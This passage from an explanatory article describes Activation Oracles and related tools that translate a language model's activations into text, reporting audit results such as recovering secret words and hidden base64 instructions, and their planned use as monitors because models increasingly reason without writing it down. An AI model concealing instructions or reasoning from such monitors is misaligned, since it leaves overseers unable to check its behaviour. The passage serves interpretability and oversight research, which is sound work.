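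An Activation Oracle receives activations and a question, then answers in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the activations. Unlike an NLA, an oracle learns from examples with known answers and has no reconstructor.

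One test used 20 versions of Google's Gemma, each of which gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed hidden instructions written in base64, and the oracle identified them 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including methods that use only the model's outputs.

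*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might do well on simpler tasks by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that. The secret words are a good control for this because they were not in the prompts. Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about invented people, then gave them only a person's name. Oracles for the open models recovered about 14 percent of the facts, compared with 5 percent without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35 percent.

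Oracles often guess wrongly, and they are not trained to express doubt. A question can also suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether a model has represented the user as Russian, "yes" can be a plausible answer even without evidence in the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by about 10 percent in either direction. An NLA gets no hint from a question, so an unprompted mention of Russian is more informative, but it may never mention the property the researcher cares about.

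### From audits to monitoring

In May 2026, NLAs took too much computation for routine use. They had to generate hundreds of words for each activation, and reading every token was impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. By December, according to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use.

The interpretability team changed its priorities partly because it has been difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while translating its internal states into text has proved tractable. Translation has also become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's words could miss more. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.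 But the team does not yet consider the translations reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
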